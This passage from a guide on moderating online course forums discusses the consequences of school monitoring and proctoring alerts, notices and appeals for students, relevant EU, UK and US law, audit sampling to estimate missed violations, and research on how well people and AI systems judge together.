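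The worst harms came from what schools and police did after an alert. In 2023, Gaggle flagged a chat in which a 13-year-old in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans, after friends teased her by calling her Mexican. Police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Tennessee requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school hadn't used the product as intended and that the incident should have been "a teachable moment".

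In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those pupils may well have needed emergency care, but the figures don't show how many.

Knowing the context of an alert doesn't help if the person in charge ignores it. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026), a column critical of school monitoring, describes an Arizona student who typed a joke about shooting up the school while drafting an email to a teacher about a bad grade. He read the joke aloud to his mother and deleted it, but monitoring software had captured it, and the principal phoned within the hour. The school suspended him even though his mother explained the joke and he had a spotless record.

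Software can also do damage before anyone responds. In Lawrence, Gaggle deleted a student's portrait of two girls in tank tops as suspected child pornography, and security guards took the photographer out of class for questioning. EFF cites a report that even administrators couldn't see the images Gaggle had flagged. A lawsuit against the district alleges that Gaggle also intercepted messages in which students asked staff for help. A forum should use soft deletion and never hide a possible plea for help without alerting a person.

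### Exam flags that nobody reviewed

Proctoring software monitors students through their webcams and flags behaviour that might be cheating. In May 2021, ProctorU stopped selling a version without human proctors. ProctorU (2021) said that schools and testing bodies had reviewed only about 11% of the sessions its software flagged, and that reviewing a one-hour exam taken by 150 students could take nine hours. It also said the software could implicate students for rubbing their eyes or having a barking dog. The company had a commercial interest in making these claims because it also sold human proctoring. Higher Ed Dive reported that, under the new arrangement, a trained proctor and one other person had to verify suspicious behaviour before the instructor made the final decision.

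ProctorU also cited an audit at the University of Iowa, where a central office had offered to review alerts for instructors. According to The Gazette, 73% of instructors declined, and 14% of the alerts in their courses were reviewed. In the courses that accepted the offer, more than 90% were. ProctorU summarised the audit as finding that faculty reviewed just 14% of flagged sessions, but that figure covers only the courses whose instructors declined. If all the courses had similar numbers of alerts, the overall rate would have been about 35%. The two groups probably differed because reviewing alerts was the central office's job, while for instructors it was an extra task after an exam.

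Iowa's auditors worried that cheating would go undetected if no one reviewed the flags, while EFF argued that instructors were punishing flagged students without watching the recordings. Neither the audit nor ProctorU's figure shows how often either problem occurred.

In a California bar exam, the company ExamSoft flagged over 3,000 people, more than a third of test takers. The state bar reviewed the flags before acting on them, then cleared 98% of those people and implicated 47. ExamSoft had told senators that trained people reviewed its recordings and that a second person checked any discrepancies. EFF reasonably asks why so many false flags remained after that process.

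A New Zealand university handled an even larger share of flags by sorting them first. It asked ExamSoft to set broad parameters, and the software flagged 6,670 of 8,188 exams in one semester. Invigilators watched only 351 recordings, chosen after a review of the comments attached to the flags. They referred 13 cases for investigation, and the university confirmed ten, according to Critic's *ExamSoft Flagged 80% of Exams for Review Last Sem*. The process still delayed the grades of 87 students. The figures do not show how many students cheated in the recordings that nobody watched.

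This evidence is now old, and comparable review rates for 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. Some universities have cut back on proctoring. The University of Colorado Boulder decided not to provide a campus-wide service, and its *Online Proctoring Needs Assessment* cites reduced use, rising licence costs and adverse effects on students as the reasons. However, its business school kept the Proctorio software for 2024–25. A university that still uses automated flags should measure its own review rate.

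### Finding out where escalation went wrong

These cases went wrong in different ways, so they may need different remedies. More reviewers would have helped in Iowa but would have made little difference in Tennessee, where the girl had typed the words and the law required the school to report any threat of mass violence.

| What went wrong | How it shows in the records | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed the flag | Many alerts have no reviewer's name, or nobody opened them | Put one named person in charge of each shift's alerts, and stop generating more than that person can read |
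| Reviewers lacked context | The next person clears most cases soon after seeing the thread or the assignment | Send that material with the alert, and give reviewers a calendar of assignments on violent or distressing subjects |
| Each stage left the decision to another | Several people opened the case, but hardly anyone dismissed anything or recorded a decision | Write down what each person may dismiss and must decide, and tell earlier reviewers how their cases ended |
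| The response was out of proportion | Police visits, suspensions or deleted work follow posts that staff later judge harmless | Begin with a private conversation, and require a second senior person's agreement before discipline or a police report, except in immediate danger |

The third problem is the easiest to miss, because the log records plenty of human involvement. Proctorio told senators that its software did not determine whether anyone had cheated and that exam administrators were obliged to analyse the evidence. At Iowa, which used Proctorio, most instructors neither accepted the university's help nor reviewed most of the alerts themselves. A similar gap could arise in a FutureLearn course if the moderation agency assumed that the university would contact a distressed learner while the university assumed that the platform had done so. The agency and the university should agree in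 writing who contacts the learner.

How many false alarms a course can tolerate depends on what happens to the students flagged. Suppose six posts in the invented course come from students who need urgent help, and two-thirds of alerts are non-issues, as in Lawrence. Staff would have to follow up 18 alerts over the term to reach all six. The 12 unnecessary follow-ups are a minor drawback if each is a quiet call from a counsellor, but if police visit the students instead, those mistakes could discourage students from writing honestly or asking for help. For suspected cheating, a mild first response might be a note like the University of Iowa's template for instructors, which tells a student that noise in the room seems to have triggered the flag and that the instructor doesn't believe they committed misconduct.

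Course staff can test the urgent route before they need it. On a Sunday evening, someone could put a clearly labelled test post in a private copy of the forum and time how long a duty contact takes to confirm that they have taken over. Security and the backup contact should know that a drill will happen some time that month, so that nobody calls the police. If nobody has taken over by Monday morning, the course should change the phone number or the duty contact before trying to improve the classifier.

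## Telling students, hearing appeals and meeting legal duties

Students suing the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, allege that Gaggle removed their work without warning. According to the complaint, described in Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (2025), they learned files were missing only by comparing their school accounts with personal backups, and getting the work back took months. A course forum can avoid this by telling students about every removal immediately and giving them a quick way to challenge it.

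### What a notice should contain

A student who posted five times in a week may not know which post was removed, so the notice should link to a copy that only the student can see. It should give the rule, the words that broke it, whether software flagged the post, and who has read it since. If nobody has read it yet, the notice should include when a reviewer will. The student should get a second message once the reviewer has decided, even if the reviewer restores the post.

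Students also need to know whether they have lost credit, and how to correct the post or contest the decision. The notice should leave out the name of anyone who reported the post. It can also leave out the classifier's score, since a student can't do much with a figure like "toxicity 0.83".

Here is an example for a history student who quoted a slur from a wartime poster:

> Hi Daniel,
>
> This afternoon I hid your reply to Priya in "Week 6: Propaganda at home". You can still read it at the link below, but your classmates can't.
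>
> Rule 3 allows slurs only in quotations from a named source. Your second sentence contains one, and I couldn't see quotation marks or a source.
>
> Software flagged the post because of that word. I then read your post and the message it answers, and decided to hide it. I don't think you meant to insult anyone, and this is not a misconduct finding.
>
> You keep your participation mark for now. If you add the source and republish by Friday at 5 pm, the mark stands and the post keeps its original date.
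>
> If you think I got this wrong, press "Appeal" by the same time. Dr Osei, who has had no part in this decision, will read the whole thread and reply within two working days. You will keep the mark while you wait.
>
> Hannah Reid, forum reviewer

The option to republish resembles Packback's, but Daniel can also appeal without changing anything.

Explaining why a post was removed may prevent later removals. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, found that Reddit users who received explanations were less likely to break the rules again. As *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) notes, whether a person or a bot gave the explanation made no significant difference. But moderators chose which removals to explain, so the explanations may not have caused all of the improvement.

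### Designing the appeal

Suppose Daniel appeals because the first post in the thread names the poster and reproduces its text. Hannah read only Priya's message, so she missed this. Dr Osei should read the thread from the top before looking at Hannah's reason, then decide whether the post broke the rule.

Two working days is a reasonable default for answering an appeal, but an appeal over a homework question due tomorrow needs an answer tonight. The person hearing the appeal must also be able to remedy the harm to the student. Restoring a post after the discussion has moved on does little for a student whose mark depended on classmates' replies, so Dr Osei should be able to award the credit or extend the deadline without asking the person who removed the post.

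Hearing appeals is manageable in the invented course, where the fallible reviewer removed 64 violations and about 25 acceptable posts. Suppose 15 of the 25 students with acceptable posts appeal, along with six of the 64 whose posts broke the rules. At 15 minutes each, the 21 appeals would take just over five hours. If the person hearing them has the same error rates as the first reviewer but makes mistakes independently, they would restore about 14 of the 15 acceptable posts and one of the six violations.

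The reversal rate is about 71%, although only 28% of the original removals were mistakes. Students with good cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is a poor estimate of how often reviewers are wrong. About 11 acceptable posts would also stay hidden, ten of them because the students who wrote them never appealed. A short appeal form with no fee and no penalty for losing might reduce that number.

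Staff should record why each successful appeal succeeded, because the remedies differ:

| Why the appeal succeeded | What to change |
|---|---|
| The reviewer missed something earlier in the thread | Show reviewers more of the thread for that kind of post |
| The rule was unclear | Rewrite it and add the post as a worked example |
| The reviewer misapplied a clear rule | Use the post as a practice case |
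| Software hid an acceptable post with a high score | Check similar posts, and raise the threshold for hiding if several show the same fault |

Appeals mostly reveal wrongful removals, because students rarely contest a decision to leave their own posts up. A course that adjusted its thresholds using only removals overturned on appeal would gradually let more abuse through. Students who report a post should therefore be able to request a second review if the first reviewer dismisses the report, and staff should weigh overturned removals against violations found in the audit sample.

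Software could help the person hearing an appeal, but how it presents its advice matters. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to report illegal posts in a mock social media feed and choose the German legal provision each one broke. Some saw a single AI suggestion with a reason, some saw arguments for and against several provisions, and some had no help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against chose the right provision more often than those who saw one suggestion. A single suggestion saved time when it was correct, but didn't improve people's written reasons and sometimes made them worse.

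The participants were reporting posts, not hearing appeals. The slower method still suits appeals, because there are few of them and the person hearing one might copy the original decision. If Dr Osei uses AI at all, it should set out the best case for restoring the post and the best case for keeping it hidden.

### Whether people find human decisions fairer

Experiments give limited support to the idea that students will accept a removal more readily if a person made it, and the most direct comparisons are a few years old. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI Moderates Online Content*, told 676 people that AI, human moderators or both had checked posts for hate speech or suicidal thoughts. Overall, participants trusted AI as much as they trusted people. Letting them give the algorithm feedback increased their trust.

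Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who was said to have made them. Users considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries of other users. But whether they agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it.

In another experiment, Yurrita and colleagues tested human oversight separately from explanations and the chance to contest a decision, which often come with it (*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, 2023; also described in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, 2025). They gave 267 people a fictional loan decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found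 no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

Offering an appeal doesn't always make automated moderation seem fairer or more trustworthy. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several kinds of appeal against automated social media decisions, and none did better on either measure than having no appeal. In their written appeals, participants often objected to automated moderation itself or to inconsistent rules, which no individual appeal could fix.

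None of these participants had lost marks in a course, and a student who had might care much more about speaking to a person. Even so, a course shouldn't rely on "a human reviewed this" in place of a clear reason. It also shouldn't judge its moderation mainly by how fair it feels to students, because a courteous notice could make them accept a wrong decision.

### When data protection law requires a person

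Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When relying on a contract or consent, the organisation must let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

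Hiding a post until the evening probably isn't significant enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. A misconduct penalty could be, and so could an automatic loss of credit that made a student fail the course. European regulators' guidance also warns organisations against adding a token reviewer to avoid Article 22. A reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, Article 22 of the GDPR could cover an AI-writing detector if the misconduct officer nearly always followed its result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a decision, and that providing a complex formula isn't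 enough.

The European Union's 2026 amendments to its AI Act state that they don't affect the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission separately proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. The UK has already replaced its version of that article through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. The Act generally allows more automated decisions than Article 22 but still requires organisations to let people contest significant ones and obtain human intervention.

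### Whether the EU AI Act covers forum moderation

The AI Act puts stricter rules on systems it classifies as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses in education, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests, but does not include forum moderation.

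The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page lists software that proposes grades for work counting towards a final mark as an example of a high-risk system. Software that checks homework for plagiarism is not high-risk, because it doesn't monitor students during a test. Software that alerts staff to bullying in school corridors is not high-risk either. A classifier that looks for insults or scams in a course forum is therefore probably outside the education entries.

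The high-risk rules probably cover a system that scores posts for a participation grade. Software that withdraws credit for a badly phrased question is harder to classify, since it enforces a forum rule but may also be assessing the quality of a student's work. A university that wants to avoid the high-risk rules should keep moderation and grading separate.

Adding a reviewer wouldn't change whether the system is high-risk under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the guidelines state that human involvement has no effect on the classification because it doesn't change what the system is for. The guidelines aren't binding, however, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

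Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using it to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority. These duties don't yet apply to education because the 2026 amendments postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

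Organisations that use AI, even an ordinary forum classifier, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, taking account of the people they use the AI on. The amended wording doesn't require any particular level of knowledge. Teaching reviewers where the classifier tends to fail, as recommended earlier, would be a sensible way to meet this duty.

### Open forums, closed forums and the Digital Services Act

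The EU's Digital Services Act has the clearest rule about human involvement in appeals. Under Article 20, an online platform must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a moderation decision. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, and the platform may not decide them solely by automated means. A post's author and the people who reported it can both complain.

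Article 20 applies only to services that spread information to the public. According to the Act's introductory text, a group that people must join is public only if it admits them automatically, without human selection. A forum for students whom a university has admitted and enrolled is therefore very likely outside the rule. A MOOC that accepts anyone who registers is probably covered if a company runs the platform. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are generally exempt.

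Other parts of the Act apply to hosting services of any size. As Sekwenz and colleagues explain, Article 16 requires these services to let people report illegal content. Article 17 requires them to give reasons for removing a post, including whether they used automation, and to explain how to challenge the decision. That requirement doesn't cover deceptive bulk advertising, so a forum needn't explain its removals to the fake accounts that post it. These duties might apply to a company that hosts a closed course forum. It is less clear whether they apply to a publicly funded university running its own, because the Act covers services that people normally pay for.

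### Free speech and student records

The First Amendment restricts public universities in the United States, but generally not private ones. In *Papish* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a state university could not expel a student for distributing a newspaper the university considered indecent. Instructors have more control over coursework, and can keep a forum on topic or grade a weak argument harshly. But a rule against "offensive" posts would be legally risky if reviewers used it to remove one side of a debate, and hiring a company to apply the rule probably wouldn't protect the university. The First Amendment does not protect true threats. If the removal of a post leads to suspension, a public institution must tell the student the accusation and give them a chance to respond.

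Universities in England must take reasonably practicable steps to secure lawful speech for students and staff. The Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 strengthened this duty from 1 August 2025. Under a separate condition set by the regulator, the Office for Students, views expressed in course-related discussions are presumed unlikely to amount to harassment unless evidence shows otherwise. Daniel's quotation would be much easier to defend under these rules than the same slur aimed at Priya. A student who exhausts the university's complaints process can usually go to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews complaints in England and Wales.

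Moderation also creates records about students. The US Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers institutions that receive federal education funds, and it defines education records broadly enough to include many flags, notices and appeal files. Students can ask to see their own records, and the institution must respond within 45 days. The institution may share records with a moderation company that does work its staff would otherwise do, if it directly controls how the company uses and keeps them. In an emergency, the institution may also give information to people who need it to protect someone's health or safety.

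FERPA lets students see their records and ask for corrections to inaccurate ones, but they can't use it to reargue a grade, so it doesn't replace an appeal. The GDPR gives students in Europe a similar right to see their data. Reviewers should therefore write every note assuming the student may read it. They should keep the names of people who reported the post in a separate field, so staff can leave them out of the student's copy.

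### What the Lawrence court has decided

Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence school district in August 2025. They claim that monitoring everyone's accounts without suspicion is an illegal search under the Fourth Amendment, and that flagging and removing their creative work and journalism violates the First. They seek damages and a permanent order against using the monitoring software Gaggle. The district denies violating students' rights, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*.

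The district's lawyers asked the court to dismiss many of the claims because the district had stopped using Gaggle. The Lawrence Times' *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit* reports that the lawyers didn't mention the switch to ManagedMethods until reporters asked. In November the students amended their complaint to cover the new software.

Judge Kathryn Vratil rejected the district's argument in April 2026. Apart from changing vendors, she wrote, the defendants "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior," according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She let the First and Fourth Amendment claims against the district continue but removed the school board and two administrators from the case. Students who have graduated can no longer seek an order against the monitoring because it no longer affects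 them.

The students' clearest victory so far is over public records. In October 2025, student journalists requested contracts and messages about the change of vendor. The district estimated that the requests could involve 10,000 documents and cost almost $13,000 to process, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* (2026). Vratil ruled in April 2026 that the district had broken Kansas law by failing to respond properly in time, and in June that it hadn't acted in good faith. In July she ordered it to pay $112,425 in legal fees and $1,055 in costs, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026).

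That payment was for mishandling the records requests, and the court has yet to decide whether the monitoring violated either amendment. Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, reports that a jury trial is set for January 2027. The students also allege that the district never honoured a promise to exempt student journalists.

Even a complete win for the students might give universities little guidance on course forums. Students write forum posts for classmates and instructors to read, so they would have a weaker claim to privacy than pupils whose school scans their private documents. The records rulings are easier to apply. A public university should be ready to produce, on request, its moderation contract and the messages in which staff chose the software.

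### Does having a person in the process satisfy the law?

A human reviewer doesn't resolve every legal concern, though vendors and universities sometimes act as if one does. A reviewer can make a real difference under Article 22 of the GDPR if they have the power and time to reach a different decision. They make little difference under the First Amendment, because censorship by a public university can be just as unlawful when a person does it. Gaggle says that people review what its software flags, but Lawrence was still taken to court.

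Ben Green (2022) goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and correcting only those. He also argues that the policies make faulty software seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person supposedly checking it. If something goes wrong, that person may be blamed for a decision made by the agency that bought the software.

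Green proposes moving the burden to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

Other scholars accept much of this evidence but see more value in human involvement. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that besides correcting errors, people can give reasons, take responsibility, slow a process down or treat someone with dignity. They think lawmakers too often add a person without specifying which of these jobs the person should do or providing the means to do it. To address the weaknesses of human overseers, Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes checks on them such as collective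 decisions and duties to give reasons.

Green's first point fits the earlier evidence from hospital clinicians and Iowa's exam alerts fairly well. But Green was writing about government decisions, some of which can deprive people of their liberty or income. A removed forum post can usually be restored within hours, so a less reliable reviewer is acceptable as long as the student knows about the removal and can appeal. This reasoning doesn't apply to misconduct cases, where an accusation can do harm before anyone hears the appeal.

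A university could apply Green's test on a small scale. For example, before letting software hide personal attacks, it could hide 40 acceptable posts in a private copy of the forum and count how many its reviewers restore. If they restore only half, the university should not use the software this way until the reviewers do better, even if its policy guarantees human review.

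## Measuring whether the combination works

A forum can have a well-tested classifier and well-trained reviewers and still make poor decisions. Staff should measure the whole process, from a student's post to the final decision, and compare its results with what the software and the reviewers would each have decided alone. They must test all three on the same posts. If they tested the software in a quiet spring term and the reviewers during an autumn spam attack, they couldn't tell whether a difference came from the moderation method or from the posts.

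Counting alerts can't replace this comparison. When Budington asked the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, for evidence that Gaggle worked, the district sent the number of alerts it had received in each category. Gaggle cited a survey in which 95% of its users said the product helped keep students safe. Neither the counts nor the survey shows how many alerts were wrong or how many students in danger the system missed.

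### Finishing the invented course

In the invented course, the reviewer who misses 20% of violations and wrongly removes 5% of acceptable posts takes down 64 of the 80 flagged violations and about 25 of the 495 wrongly flagged posts. The other 36 of the 100 violations stay on the forum, 20 because the software never flagged them and 16 because the reviewer let them through.

| Process | Violations removed | Violations left up | Acceptable posts removed | Staff hours |
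|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Software removes every flagged post | 80 | 20 | 495 | 0 |
| Reviewer reads every post, without software | 80 | 20 | 495 | At least 83 |
| Reviewer reads every flagged post | 64 | 36 | 25 | 29 |
| Reviewer reads the 200 highest-scoring flags | 48 | 52 | 7 | 10 |

The software and the reviewer have the same error rates here, so either one working alone would remove the same numbers of posts. The reviewer's row probably overstates wrongful removals, because people rarely remove posts that are obviously fine. If the reviewer wrongly removed only 0.5% of the acceptable posts that the software hadn't flagged, the reviewer's wrongful removals would total about 72, not 495.

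Adding the reviewer to the software prevents 470 wrong removals but leaves 16 more violations up. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how heavily each kind of error and the reviewer's time are weighted. The weights used earlier to set thresholds were 20 for a missed violation, 40 for a wrong removal and 1 for a three-minute review. With those weights, the total penalty is 20,200 if the software removes every flagged post and 2,285 if a person reviews every flag, but only 2,000 if every post is published.

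At those weights, reviewing every flag is slightly worse than removing nothing. The 375 lower-scoring flags contain only 20 violations, and this reviewer does more harm than good on posts so likely to be acceptable. Reviewing only the 200 highest-scoring flags gives a total of 1,520, the best result in the table. A course that gave more weight to missed violations, or had better reviewers, might benefit from reviewing all 575. Staff can't tell whether reviewing every flag is better than removing nothing unless they include "publish everything" in the comparison.

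The table also leaves out what happens before and after the review. If the forum hides flagged posts while they await review, 495 students, rather than 25, temporarily lose acceptable posts. After the appeals described earlier, about 11 acceptable posts remain removed and 37 violations remain visible.

### When reviewers repeat the software's mistakes

The figure of 25 wrong removals assumes that the software's flag on an acceptable post doesn't make reviewers more likely to misjudge it. If reviewers instead uphold half of the wrong flags, they remove about 248 acceptable posts, and only about one in five of the removals they approve is correct.

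Automation bias could cause this, but so could posts that are hard for both software and people to judge. For example, a careful reviewer who never saw the flag might still misjudge a slur quoted without quotation marks. Hiding the score would help with automation bias but not with hard posts, where reviewers need to see the thread or have a clearer rule.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the mistakes of people and models are. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a claim was true or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The majority answer from three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet's answer was right 65.3% of the time. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, people and models scored about 0.41, while Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60.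 A person was therefore a more useful check on a model than the other model was, though people's errors were still far from independent of the models' errors.

On the questions Sonnet got wrong, people working without help were right 36.7% of the time, while people who saw three possible answers from the model were right 20.6% of the time. Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 61.7% with the model's answers, because people who saw them did better on the questions Sonnet got right. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison between groups doesn't prove that the help caused the change, and they chose questions that models found difficult. Still, a course that tracked only reviewers' overall accuracy could miss a similar decline, so it should calculate their accuracy separately for posts the software got wrong.

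A course could test this with 200 old posts: 100 violations, 50 acceptable posts that the software flagged and 50 that it didn't. Some reviewers would judge all 200 without knowing what the software had decided. Others would see only the flagged posts, displayed as in the real queue. Staff would compare both groups' decisions with labels that other people had agreed on beforehand. If the software had flagged about 80 of the violations, having one reviewer per post in each group would require about 330 judgments, which would take about 17 hours. Reviewers who removed 5% of the 50 wrongly flagged posts would take down two or three, while reviewers who removed half would take down 25, so even this small test would expose a serious problem.

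Staff would then have to scale the results to the real forum, since half of the test posts are violations but only 1% of the course's posts are. For example, each of the 50 wrongly flagged test posts represents about ten posts in the course.

### Estimating what nobody flagged

The table and the 200-post test don't show how many violations the software is missing this term. We know that the 9,425 unflagged posts in the invented course contain 20 violations, but staff in a real course would have to estimate the number from an audit sample.

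A random audit of 500 unflagged posts would find about one violation on average, and about a third of the time it would find none. If a random sample of n posts contains no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence, by a common approximation called the "rule of three". Here that is 0.6%, or roughly 57 violations. With 57 misses, the software's recall would be 58% instead of 80%, and the whole process would have removed fewer than half of the violations.

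Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, suggest estimating the rate of missed violations to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence. That is feasible for a platform with millions of posts. To estimate 20 violations among 9,425 posts that precisely, the course would have to read about 7,800 posts. Meta's *Prevalence metric* also notes that measuring rare violations requires very large samples. A single course should therefore report its estimate as a range, and a university could combine audits from several courses that use the same rules and software.

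Auditors can find more missed violations without reading more posts by sampling more heavily where violations are likely. Suppose the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged posts contain 14 of the 20 missed violations, and the other 8,425 contain six. If auditors drew 200 posts at random from the first group and 300 from the second, they would expect to find about three violations, compared with about one in a simple random sample of 500 posts.

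They must then weight the results. Each sampled post from the high-scoring group represents five posts (1,000 ÷ 200), and each from the other group represents about 28 (8,425 ÷ 300). If they find three violations in the first group and none in the second, the estimated total is 15. Without the weights, the estimate would be 57 (3 ÷ 500 × 9,425). In this example, the weighted audit is about as precise as a random sample of 790 posts.

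The method doesn't need an accurate classifier, because people still decide what counts as a violation. A poor classifier only makes the sampling less efficient. In simulations on 1.7 million news comments, Wei and colleagues found that the best versions of the method halved the labelling required, while the worst did no better than random sampling. They recommend dividing the posts into score bands that each hold the same number, then using a small pilot sample to decide how many to draw from each. About 4% of the unfiltered comments in their test were toxic, so a course with far fewer misses may gain less.

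Even if auditors found no violations in the 300 low-scoring posts they sampled, the full low-scoring group could still contain about 84. Any insults that the software confidently scored as harmless would be in this group, so auditors shouldn't put nearly all their effort into the high-scoring posts.

Staff can't treat the reviewers' ordinary work as an audit either. Reviewers read the highest-scoring posts first, so the rate of violations among the posts they read is higher than the rate across all posts. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) describes how to correct for this by calculating the rate within each score band and weighting the bands by size. That works only if the posts reviewed in each band are typical of it, which they won't be if students reported many of them.

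### Mistakes by the auditors

Even a few mistakes by auditors can greatly inflate an estimate of rare violations. If an auditor wrongly marks 5% of acceptable posts as violations, an audit of 500 unflagged posts will produce about 25 false positives alongside the one real violation. Staff who scaled that up to all unflagged posts would conclude that the software had missed almost 500 violations.

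Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample. If 0.1% of what people see breaks a rule and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of the rest, about half of its supposed violations are false. Pinterest therefore concentrates on keeping false positives low. The company can also correct the estimate with this formula:

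true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

The correction would help little in a single course, because chance variation in the 25 false discoveries would be much larger than the one real violation. Instead, a second person should check every violation an auditor finds, without knowing who marked it, and a third should settle disagreements. Rereading these posts, about 26 in all, takes little more than an hour.

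Auditors can also look for posts that the classifier's score wouldn't pick out. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) had a small language model label discussions among programmers and rate features such as subtle criticism and rising tension. They trained a second model to predict from those ratings which labels were wrong. On 898 discussions that people had also labelled, it caught 69% of the mistakes by flagging 80 discussions. Flagging the labels in which the language model expressed least confidence caught 14%, though that method flagged only 15 discussions. Flagging disagreements with another language model caught 5%, with 87 discussions flagged. A course could draw part of its audit from long threads with rising tension, as long as it weighted them like any other group.

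Student reports can reveal individual violations that moderation missed, but they are a poor measure of how many it missed. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the share of views that went to violating content. A fall in reports might mean that the forum has improved or that students have stopped bothering to report.

### What research says about combining people and AI

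Outside moderation, researchers have run hundreds of experiments on whether people and AI do better together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, they divided each difference in average performance by the spread of the results. On this scale, called Hedges' g, 0.2 is conventionally a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

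Combinations of people and automated systems did better than people alone (+0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). Compared with the better of the two, combinations did worse when participants chose among fixed options (−0.27) and better when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The gain on creative tasks could have been due to chance, since it rested on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

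The results also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Combinations gained 0.46 when people were better and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In a bird identification experiment with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore the AI.

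This result is now dated, because most of the systems were not generative AI. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, updated it in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. As of October 2026, combinations still did better than people alone (+0.53) and worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone, and it shrank to −0.20 without the outliers. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so errors by the agents could also have affected the averages.

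Deciding whether to remove a post is a decision task and drafting a forum reply is a creative one, so the 2024 results suggest that human review would work better for AI drafts than for AI flags. But in more than 95% of the systems in that analysis, people received an AI's input and made the final decision on each case. A forum that shows reviewers only the flagged posts divides the work instead, because the software clears the rest. Only three of the 2024 experiments assigned separate parts of a task in advance, too few to show whether doing so helps. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results, although other features of those experiments might explain the difference. FaciHub's trial can't show whether reviewing drafts helps, because no group received unreviewed replies.

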